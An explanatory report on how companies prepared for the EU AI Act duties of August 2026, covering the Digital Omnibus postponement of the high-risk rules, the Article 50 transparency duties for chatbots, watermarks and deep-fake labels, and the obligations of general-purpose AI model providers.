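# How companies prepared for the EU AI Act obligations of August 2026

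## What began to apply to companies on 2 August 2026, and what was postponed?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages over several years. On 2 August 2026 the transparency duties in Article 50 began to apply. For instance, makers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and companies that publish deep fakes must label them. On the same day the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The rules had already applied to their makers for a year.

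The Act's heaviest duties, on "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to start that day too, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.

### Levels of risk

The Act imposes stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. At the next level, companies may sell and use high-risk systems, but only under detailed requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Limited-risk systems are subject to the transparency duties in Article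 50. The Act requires very little of other systems, such as spam filters. The Commission considers that most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

The high-risk level has two branches, whose rules now apply from different dates. One covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Lawyers often call these "stand-alone" systems. The other covers AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, which already fall under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system in these products can be high-risk because it serves as a safety component, as in robot-assisted surgery.

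A system can fall under more than one level. For example, a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants has had to meet Article 50 since August 2026 and will also have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027.

### Systems and models

The four levels apply to AI systems, and the Act treats the models inside them separately. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the Article 3 definition of an AI system: a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A general-purpose AI model is a component of such systems. It can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products.

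A large language model counts as a model, while a chatbot built on it, with its interface, instructions and filters, counts as a system. The same model may be used in a travel assistant, a contract-review tool and a CV sorter, each with its own level of risk. Its maker usually cannot know all the uses in advance, which is a reason to give model makers their own duties, such as documenting the model for the companies that build on it. Most companies never make a general-purpose model, and the Act applies to them only through systems.

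### Providers and deployers

A company's obligations also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

A software firm that sells a customer-service chatbot to shops is a provider. A furniture shop that subscribes to the chatbot and runs it on its website is a deployer. A bank that builds its own chatbot, gives it the bank's name and uses it to answer customers is both, because "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use.

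The words "has one developed" in the definition cover some companies that would not think of themselves as AI developers. On a plain reading, a hotel chain that pays a contractor to build a booking assistant and launches it under the chain's own name is a provider, even though nobody at the chain wrote any code. A company's role is determined separately for each tool, so it may be the provider of one system and the deployer of thirty others.

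### The timetable as amended

The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The right-hand column gives each date as it was before the Omnibus. For the high-risk rules, those dates come from an earlier version of the same timeline.

| Date | What starts to apply | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff | Same |
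| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 transparency duties; the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI output by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" systems and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) |
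| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 |

General-purpose models appear twice because their obligations and the enforcement of those obligations began on different dates. Model makers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* lists 2 August 2027 as the deadline for models on the market before August 2025. In August 2026, authorities also began to enforce the prohibitions that had applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency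 requirements* (2026).

Marking means adding a machine-readable signal, such as a watermark, to AI output. Only providers whose systems were already on the market got four extra months to comply. A company that launched a new image generator on 3 August 2026 had to mark its output from the first day. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026), told clients that the watermarking requirement as a whole was postponed to December, which is too broad. Since 2 December 2026, the marking duty has covered both old and new systems.

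The later start dates also allow more high-risk systems to avoid the high-risk requirements. Under Article 111 of the amended Act, a system that reached the market before the start date becomes subject to those requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) states in its recitals that if one unit was lawfully sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A provider that first sells a CV sorter in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it, unchanged, without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the old timetable, they would have applied from the first sale. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

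### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The amending law came out of a wider campaign to cut EU regulation. In November 2024 the EU's leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission responded from February 2025 with ten "omnibus" packages, each changing several existing laws (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The AI proposal was part of the seventh package.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, proposed postponing the high-risk rules mainly because member states were late in naming their authorities and the bodies that assess products, and the technical standards that companies would follow did not exist. Under the proposal, the rules would apply a set period after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available. *EU AI Act Timeline 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Annexa, gives this period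 as six months for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest possible dates, respectively.

This left the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, a little over eight months to agree. The old date remained law until they did. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April 2026, but according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they could not agree on how the Act should treat products covered by existing safety laws. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reported that they reached a deal on 7 May, after nine hours in a third round of talks. Critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech", according to Reuters's *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

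The formal steps took most of the time left before 2 August. Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and both signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EU laws normally enter into force twenty days after publication, which would have been after 2 August. The legislators therefore chose the third day after publication, citing the "imminent general application" of the Act.

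The final text dropped the link to standards and fixed the deadlines at the latest dates the Commission had proposed. This gave companies dates they could plan around, but as Paul, Weiss pointed out in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the deadlines now apply whether or not the standards are ready.

After a scandal over the chatbot Grok, the Omnibus also added a prohibition on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks it by offering a system made for that purpose, or a general image tool that foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to generate such material.

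Most of the other changes reduce what companies must do. The AI literacy duty is weaker, and some relief for small firms now extends to somewhat larger ones, which the law calls small mid-caps. Components that serve only convenience or efficiency no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger someone, which should keep some products out of the high-risk level. Machinery moves largely to its own safety law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements by August 2028. However, the Commission's AI Office gained sole supervision of most systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) concludes that the Act's core structure is unchanged, which seems right apart from the dates.

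### Why the high-risk dates moved and Article 50 stayed

High-risk duties depend heavily on things outside a company's control. The provider must show that its system meets technical requirements, and the usual way to do this in EU product law is to follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. Some systems also need an assessment by an outside body. Because the standards, guidance and authorities were all late, the European Parliament and Council of the EU concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would raise costs more than they could justify.

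Article 50 asks for less. A shop needs no harmonised standard and no certified assessor to tell visitors that they are talking to a chatbot. The legislators did not have to defend the date either, because 2 August 2026 is the Act's general starting date and the Omnibus changed only the exceptions to it. Marking is the part of Article 50 that can require engineering work on a finished product, and that is where they gave way. The Commission had proposed six months for existing systems. The final law allows four, so that providers can adapt "without disrupting the market". (The Council of the EU announced the period as three months, but it gave the same end date, 2 December.)

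The guidance for Article 50 was also late. A voluntary code on marking and labelling appeared on 10 June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) is dated 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. The argument for delay therefore applied to Article 50 too, though less strongly, but companies got extra time only for marking.

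### The mistaken August 2026 date for high-risk systems

The high-risk duties did not begin on 2 August 2026, although much press and consultancy writing from that year says they did. The law set that date until 27 July, and the European Commission's timeline listed the Annex III rules under it before the amendment. In February 2026 Annexa advised companies to "prepare as if August 2026 is the hard deadline", which was reasonable while the Omnibus was only a proposal. Writers who repeated this advice in August were describing a law that had changed. Guidance from before 27 July 2026 needs checking on this point. Later summaries such as EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* (2026) have the right dates.

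The opposite mistake, concluding from news of the AI Act's delay that nothing happened in August, is riskier for a company. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, warned its members that although the high-risk timetable had loosened, the transparency duties already applied to many of them, and they should check "without delay" whether their systems fell under Article 50. Hiring and credit software also remains subject to EU data protection law during the postponement, since that law applies alongside the AI Act and the Omnibus did not suspend it.

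## What do the transparency rules require of a company's chatbots, images and text?

Article 50 sets two duties for providers and two for deployers. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and add machine-readable marks to synthetic images, audio, video and text. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and label deep fakes and some texts on matters of public interest. In every case the information must be clear, stand out from its surroundings, and reach each person no later than their first interaction or exposure. It must also meet any accessibility rules that apply to the product or service.

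A clothing retailer with shops and a website in the EU shows how these duties divide among companies. A software supplier sells the retailer a support chatbot and a writing tool, both under the supplier's name. The retailer's staff use the writing tool for product descriptions and for an article on the safety of children's clothes. An advertising agency makes the retailer's adverts, and for the latest one it used another company's image generator to create a picture of a nonexistent fashion model wearing the retailer's coat.

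| | Retailer | Software supplier | Advertising agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | Nothing under Article 50 | Build in a notice that the customer is talking to an AI; mark longer answers | Nothing |
| Synthetic model in the advert | Nothing, if it left the use of AI to the agency | Nothing (the maker of the image generator must mark the picture) | Label the advert |
| Product description | Usually nothing | Mark the text where it is long enough | Nothing |
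| Article on product safety | Label it, unless a competent person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility | Mark the text | Nothing |

### The Commission's guidelines

Article 50 is short, and words such as "obvious" and "existing" leave room for argument. The most detailed interpretation is the European Commission's 50-page *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which gives examples for each duty. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. The law firm briefing *EU AI Act Update*, from Stephenson Harwood, points out that they still matter in practice because national authorities will be able to consult them when enforcing the rules.

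The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, under the reference C(2026) 5054, but formal adoption had to wait for the translations, according to the accompanying communication (European Commission, 2026). The official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), was last updated on 5 November. It describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, but gives no date or reference number for formal adoption.

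### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) concerns the design of a system, so the duty falls on the provider, which must build its chatbot so that customers learn they are talking to a machine, whichever shop installs it. The duty covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. The European Commission takes this to mean a two-way exchange in real time or close to it, which includes chatbots, voice assistants and humanoid robots but not spam filters, recommendation engines, translation tools or rule-based automatic replies. A virtual fitting room that shows a customer in a jacket is also excluded, although the pictures it generates may need marking.

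Many shops use both software and staff to answer customers. If an employee properly reviews a reply drafted by an AI system and then sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee, so the shop doesn't need to disclose the system. Replies that go out without human review still need the disclosure, even if an employee could have stepped in.

A single prominent notice before the first exchange will usually do, for example a greeting in which the chatbot introduces itself as an AI. The European Commission rejects several cheaper solutions if a provider relies on them alone:

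- a line in the terms and conditions
- an invisible watermark
- the word "assistant"
- a general statement that services on the website use AI
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs".

The Commission also expects reminders during the conversation in riskier settings, which include complaints handling and health, legal and financial advice. The retailer's chatbot handles complaints about late refunds and torn seams, so its supplier should plan for reminders. The chatbot must also identify itself whenever a customer asks what it is or seems unsure.

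The Act makes an exception where a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The quoted phrase comes from EU consumer law. To apply this test, the provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people outside the target audience, and then considers what an average member of that wider group would notice. The exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, an internal assistant for trained staff, and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game.

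A shop's chatbot does not qualify for the exception for obvious AI interactions. The European Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" and rules it out where a system's users include children, elderly people or others for whom the interaction is less obvious. Nearly every consumer website has such users. The Act's own wording is arguably more generous, since it refers to a reasonably well-informed person, and a provider could one day argue this in court. But few providers have reason to try, because a one-line greeting that discloses the AI is so easy to add.

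A second exception covers systems, such as an undercover agent run by software, that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. It does not cover a public hotline for reporting offences.

Providers of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or buying on someone's behalf, cannot always know in advance whom an agent will interact with. The European Commission therefore expects them to design agents to disclose that they are AI wherever they are reasonably likely to encounter a person, and to name the person or company they act for. If the retailer used an agent to negotiate prices with fabric mills by email, each email should make clear that an AI wrote it on the retailer's behalf.

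The retailer has no obligations under Article 50(1) as long as it only uses the chatbot. If it modifies the system, for instance by training it further on old customer conversations, and launches the result under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system and is responsible for the notice. In both cases, EU consumer law forbids traders to mislead customers about the main characteristics of a service.

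### Marking synthetic output

Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate or alter text, pictures, sound or video must give the output a machine-readable mark, so that software can tell it is artificial. The duty covers material that mixes human and AI work. It applies whether or not the content could deceive anyone, so it covers much more than the duty to label deep fakes. It also applies whoever uses the system, so the provider must mark even a deep fake that a private person makes for a Christmas card and has no duty to label.

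The supplier's chatbot was on the market before August 2026, so the supplier had four extra months to start marking the chatbot's answers, but no extra time to give customers the required notice.

Standard editing is exempt from marking, as are changes that do not substantially alter what the user put in. According to the European Commission, software may brighten a photograph, crop it slightly, sharpen it, remove dust spots or blur a face without marking it. A mark is needed if the software changes a person's body shape or skin colour, as a clothing retailer's might when retouching a photograph of a model. For text, correcting grammar is exempt, but a summary needs marking, as does a paraphrase that changes style, structure and meaning.

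Translation is also exempt, even though every word is new, because the Commission looks at whether the meaning has changed. This helps retailers that sell in several countries.

The guidelines also exclude some outputs from the marking duty, because marking is meant to protect people from deception. Source code and its comments need no mark, since the code is meant for a computer to process. The duty also doesn't cover single words, image captions, interface labels or messages that pass only between machines. In film, game or advertising production, only the finished piece needs a mark. Businesses may also leave internal technical material such as engineering designs unmarked if only a defined group of professionals will see it and safeguards keep it inside the company.

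Public and consumer-facing AI cannot use the exemption for industrial and business-to-business applications, but it can qualify for the others. For example, a consumer photo app that only sharpens pictures needs no marking. Stephenson Harwood told clients that public and consumer-facing AI "is not eligible for these carve-outs", which is correct only for the industrial and business-to-business exemption.

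### Signed metadata and watermarks

The Act does not prescribe a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), drafted by six independent experts, gives the most specific guidance on what a provider should build, test and document. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. A provider may choose other methods but must then show that they work.

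For images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, the Code calls for two layers of marking.

The first is signed metadata, a record attached to the file stating that an AI system generated or altered the content. The provider signs the record cryptographically so that software can check who signed it and whether anyone has tampered with it since. Providers may add details such as the system's name and the time of generation. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, reads the Code as encouraging the use of C2PA, an open format for signed provenance records, for these additional details. The weakness of metadata is that it is separate from the content itself, so a screenshot of the agency's advert creates a new file without the record.

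The second layer is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. In an image, software can change the values of many pixels by amounts too small to see. In text, a common method uses a secret key to slightly favour some words when a language model has several good candidates for the next one. Software that has the key can then count the favoured words and calculate whether they appear more often than chance would explain. This takes a fair amount of text, because a short passage contains too few word choices.

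Bontcheva and colleagues therefore set a threshold of 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 150 English words. Text below the threshold needs no watermark, and many of the retailer's product descriptions will fall below it. Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text on the web is hard to classify, because the Code's glossary lists HTML files as containers for text but treats the text shown on a website as free-form.

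Providers can also keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems have produced and compare suspect content against them. Under the Code, these methods can only supplement other measures. A single layer of marking is enough for some closed devices, such as a car's navigation system, if the output cannot leave the device.

The supplier probably did not build the language model inside its chatbot, but text is easiest to watermark while the model is generating it. Article 50 does not apply to general-purpose models as such, so the model's maker is only encouraged to offer a watermark. If the maker offers one, the supplier may rely on it and on the maker's test results, but the supplier remains responsible if the marks do not work. A supplier therefore has reason to ask about watermarking before it signs a contract for a model.

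Providers that sign the Code must, where feasible, keep existing metadata when a user feeds a marked picture into their system. They must also forbid customers to remove it deliberately, so the retailer and the agency will find a clause to that effect in the terms of the tools they use. The clause does not cover accidental loss, which can happen when website software shrinks pictures, but this is worth checking for.

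### Detection tools

The European Commission considers that a provider that marks its output but offers no means of detecting the marks has not complied. Under the Code, the provider must supply a tool that recognises each kind of mark it uses. This can be a public specification, a program to download or an online service. The public must have access to the tool if they may see the content.

The detection tool must be free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if detection is expensive to run. Even then, it may not charge authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or civil society organisations. The result must be understandable to a layperson and, where feasible, show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. If users have to upload content, the provider must delete it immediately after the check.

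Text is again the exception because watermarks in free-form text are less reliable and can produce misleading results. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore allow providers to restrict the detector to verified experts until better methods exist. A customer who wonders whether an AI wrote the retailer's safety article may find no public tool to check it, and a visible label on the text is often the only notice an ordinary reader can use.

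### How well marking works

Article 50(2) requires technical solutions to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, "as far as this is technically feasible". Cost and the state of the art also affect what is required. The European Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small provider is not excused because it lacks the skills to use a workable technique. Providers do not have to use techniques that are still experimental. A provider may meet the four requirements through a combination of all its techniques.

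A solution is effective if people can obtain a detection result and understand it. It is reliable if the detector correctly separates the system's output from other content in normal conditions. A false alarm may do more harm than a miss, for instance if a detector attributes a photographer's work to a machine. Providers must measure error rates on material of different lengths and subjects, including content from other sources. The Code sets no numeric threshold for effectiveness and no acceptable error rate. No recognised benchmark existed when it was published, so for now providers test against their own.

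Robustness is harder to achieve because content changes as it circulates. An image may be compressed, cropped, photographed from a screen, or printed and scanned. Text may be paraphrased by a tool or translated into another language and back. The marks should survive these changes where feasible. Providers must also test against deliberate attacks. Someone might remove a watermark to pass off a fake as real, or copy one onto a genuine photograph to discredit it.

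Interoperability is the least developed of the four. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, only signed metadata had established standards in June 2026. Each watermark needs its own detector. A journalist with a picture of unknown origin may have to try one provider's tool after another, because a negative result from one doesn't rule out another provider's watermark. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to reduce this problem. They can adopt a common method for querying each other's detectors, run a shared detection service, or add a public "signpost" to the content that identifies the right detector.

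The drafters concluded that in most cases no single technique meets all four tests, so they ask for two layers. They also judged forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, too immature to satisfy the Act. They say text watermarks achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" from 200 tokens. These are expert judgements without published error rates, so they are a better guide to which tasks are harder than to how well any product performs. Two layers should work reasonably well for an image that nobody has tried to disguise, but there is much less reason to expect them to work for text that someone has copied and rewritten. The absence of a mark doesn't show that a human made the content in either case.

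### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Under Article 50(3), companies that use AI systems (deployers) must tell people when a system uses biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer their emotions or intentions or to sort them into categories, such as age groups.

The retailer would have this duty if it used a camera at the shop door to estimate each visitor's age from their face and showed them clothes for that age on a screen. A visible notice at every entrance would meet it. The European Commission gives a similar example of an exhibition room where a system assigns visitors to age groups. The retailer only has to state in the notice that the system is operating. Data protection law requires it to give further information, including its reasons for using the system, and it can provide both together. The duty also applies if the retailer analyses recordings later.

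The definition of biometric categorisation excludes a function that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. This exclusion may cover a virtual fitting room that has to read a customer's build to place a jacket on it. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are also exempt. The Commission links this exemption to the legal powers of law enforcement authorities, so a shop's own anti-theft camera is unlikely to qualify.

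Notifying people about an unlawful system does not make it lawful. For example, the retailer would generally break the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace if it used such a system on its cashiers. Emotion recognition used on customers is high-risk, and the heavier duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027.

### Labelling deep fakes

Under the first part of Article 50(4), a deployer that uses AI to make a deep fake must disclose that the content is artificial. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so the provider's invisible marking is not enough.

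The agency's advert is a deep fake on the European Commission's reading of the Act, even though the model in it resembles nobody in particular. The Act defines a deep fake as content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission considers it sufficient that a person could plausibly exist, so the definition covers a realistic invented face but not a dragon or an elephant driving a car.

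The Commission bases its argument on the rule's purpose, since an invented but believable person can mislead viewers as effectively as a copy of a real one. That is sensible policy, but it means the word "existing" excludes little except fantasy, and a court might read the word more narrowly. Until one does, an agency that publishes such an advert without a label runs the risk that national authorities will follow the interpretation they have been given.

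The coat may make the advert a deep fake even if the model does not, because the coat was generated too, including how it hangs and how the fabric catches the light. According to the Commission, a generated product image is a deep fake if it can mislead people about the product, intentionally or not, for example by making it look more appealing than it is. If the agency instead photographed the real coat on a real model and generated only the street behind them, the advert would need no label, as long as the background did not mislead anyone about the coat.

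Disclosure rules are lighter for works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose the deep fake, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work, such as in a film's credits or an exhibition leaflet. Some adverts may qualify, but the Commission reads the category strictly, and the ordinary rule applies to a piece that is both creative and informative. One of the Commission's examples of content that does not qualify is a video of a realistic synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product, where the video focuses solely on what the product does. An advert that mainly shows what a coat looks like is close to that example.

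Bontcheva and colleagues require the label to use the capital letters "AI" as its main visual element. The EU offers free icons, including one for generated and one for modified content. In user tests, people noticed and understood versions with an explanatory word better than the letters alone. The label should normally sit on the image, for instance in the top right corner, and be visible without a click. A video needs it at the start, again after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning.

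The agency must add the label because it decided whether and how to use AI. Its individual designers do not count as deployers. The European Commission states that a company that commissions an advert without controlling those decisions is not a deployer either. The retailer is therefore exempt, but it would probably be a deployer too if its marketing team had asked for a synthetic model and directed how the agency generated her.

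Stephenson Harwood advises companies to review their agency contracts so that whoever makes the decisions also has the labelling duty. A website or broadcaster that only shows the advert has no labelling duty under Article 50, so the agency should make sure, by contract if necessary, that its partners do not crop out the label after delivery. The retailer also has an interest in the label, because consumer law on misleading advertising applies to it no matter who made the picture.

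### Labelling text on matters of public interest

The second part of Article 50(4) is narrower, covering only text that an AI system has generated or manipulated and that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. "Published" means available to a fairly large and open-ended group of readers, which excludes internal memos, private letters and chatbot answers that only the customer who asked can see. The European Commission counts politics, public health, environmental protection and consumer safety among matters of public interest, along with economic, scientific or cultural developments open to public debate.

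An ordinary product description falls outside the duty. "A navy wool coat with horn buttons" informs shoppers, but not about anything that society needs to debate. Clothing companies could easily miss the Commission's added condition that the description must not include claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. If the writing tool adds that the wool is climate-neutral or that the dye is safe for babies, the retailer can no longer assume the description is exempt. A retailer with thousands of descriptions could have the tool leave such claims out, or send the descriptions that contain them to a person for review.

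The article on children's clothes clearly falls under the labelling rule because it informs the public about consumer safety. As the deployer, the retailer must label it, for example near the headline, unless two conditions are met: a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

For the first condition, the European Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. The label tells readers that a machine produced the text, so that they can decide how far to trust it. The law lets a publisher omit the label when a competent person has examined the content and someone answers for it, because readers then have that protection instead. A spelling check is not enough, because a correctly spelled article could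 still give the wrong maximum length for a drawstring on a toddler's hood. A review by a second AI system is not enough either, nor is an editorial policy that nobody applies to the article.

If the retailer's product-safety manager approves the article and a colleague then has the writing tool rework it for search engines, the retailer loses the exemption and has to label the new version unless the manager reviews it too. Correcting a comma after the review should not affect the exemption, since the rule concerns substantive changes.

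To meet the second condition, the retailer must publish who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them, for instance in the legal information on its website. Companies outside the media that sign the Code also need a written policy that names the responsible person and describes the staff and procedures for review. The Code does not require a record of each review, but a retailer may want to keep one because a general policy does not prove that anyone reviewed a particular text.

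A deep fake that the agency generated before 2 August 2026 needs no label, even if the retailer still uses it. For text, the cutoff applies to the publication date, so an article that the writing tool drafted in June and the retailer published in September needs a label, unless it has gone through the review that would exempt a new article.

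## What do the general-purpose AI rules require, and which companies do they touch?

The retailer's chatbot runs on a large language model, which its supplier probably licensed from another company. That company also has duties under the AI Act, as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. It must document the model, share information about it with the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks their models pose to society.

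Most businesses encounter these rules only as customers of model providers. A business becomes a provider if it trains a large model, retrains another company's model on a very large scale, or builds on a model whose maker has excluded the EU market.

### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, which is hard to test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use the amount of computation in training as the main criterion. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn a text prompt into images or video.

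For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. One of the Commission's example models has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold.

The training-compute threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used ten times the threshold. An unusually versatile model can still qualify below it.

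The Act sets a second threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP, for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Providers must also count toward this threshold the computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating private synthetic data, but not on safety testing.

### Duties of every model provider

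The duties depend on the class of model and on whether the provider gives it away under an open-source licence.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
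| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The first four duties come from Article 53. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request, and the Commission must protect any trade secrets in it.

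The copyright policy must explain how the provider complies with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect "reservations of rights", which authors and publishers use to forbid text and data mining of their work. A website can state such a reservation in its robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers what they may collect.

Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties because anyone can inspect their models. They still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, since publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data behind it. The European Commission does not consider a licence "free and open-source" if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

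### Added duties for systemic risk

A systemic risk, in the Act's sense, comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. It may affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 55, providers of these models must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
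- assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so they can know this before training starts. The provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced despite its size, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safeguards do not justify an exemption, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that it is absent. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

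Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that, under these duties, companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices so that the AI Office could at least see them.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce all these duties a year after they began to apply. Through the AI Office, it can now demand information, run its own evaluations, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It could already classify models as posing systemic risk during the first year.

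In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision during that first year as very cooperative. The first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, showed that the AI Office now expected providers to have drafted their documentation and appointed any representative they needed.

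Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain these models or make them "unlearn" material where that is impossible. If information about old training data is missing, or would take disproportionate effort to find, the provider must say so openly and justify the gap.

The extension can also cover newer releases, because the European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes everything the same provider later does to it. An updated version released in 2026 appears to keep the 2027 deadline if it was developed from a model that was on the market in time. Outsiders can seldom tell which releases qualify, because few companies say which training run a new version comes from.

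### What a company receives when it builds on a model

Model providers must give the firms that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. The European Commission lists the main contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, and the provider's acceptable-use policy
- its architecture, size, and input and output formats
- instructions and tools for integrating it into a product
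- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it.

The provider must supply this without being asked. The chatbot's supplier is entitled to it because it builds a system on the model. The retailer has no such right because it only uses the finished chatbot. If the retailer wants to know which model the chatbot uses, it should ask for that in its contract with the supplier.

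A firm that does not get what it needs can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for such firms, according to Mätzler. The complaint must give reasons. A supplier has good cause to use the channel, because gaps in the model's documentation make it harder for the supplier to meet its own duties under the Act.

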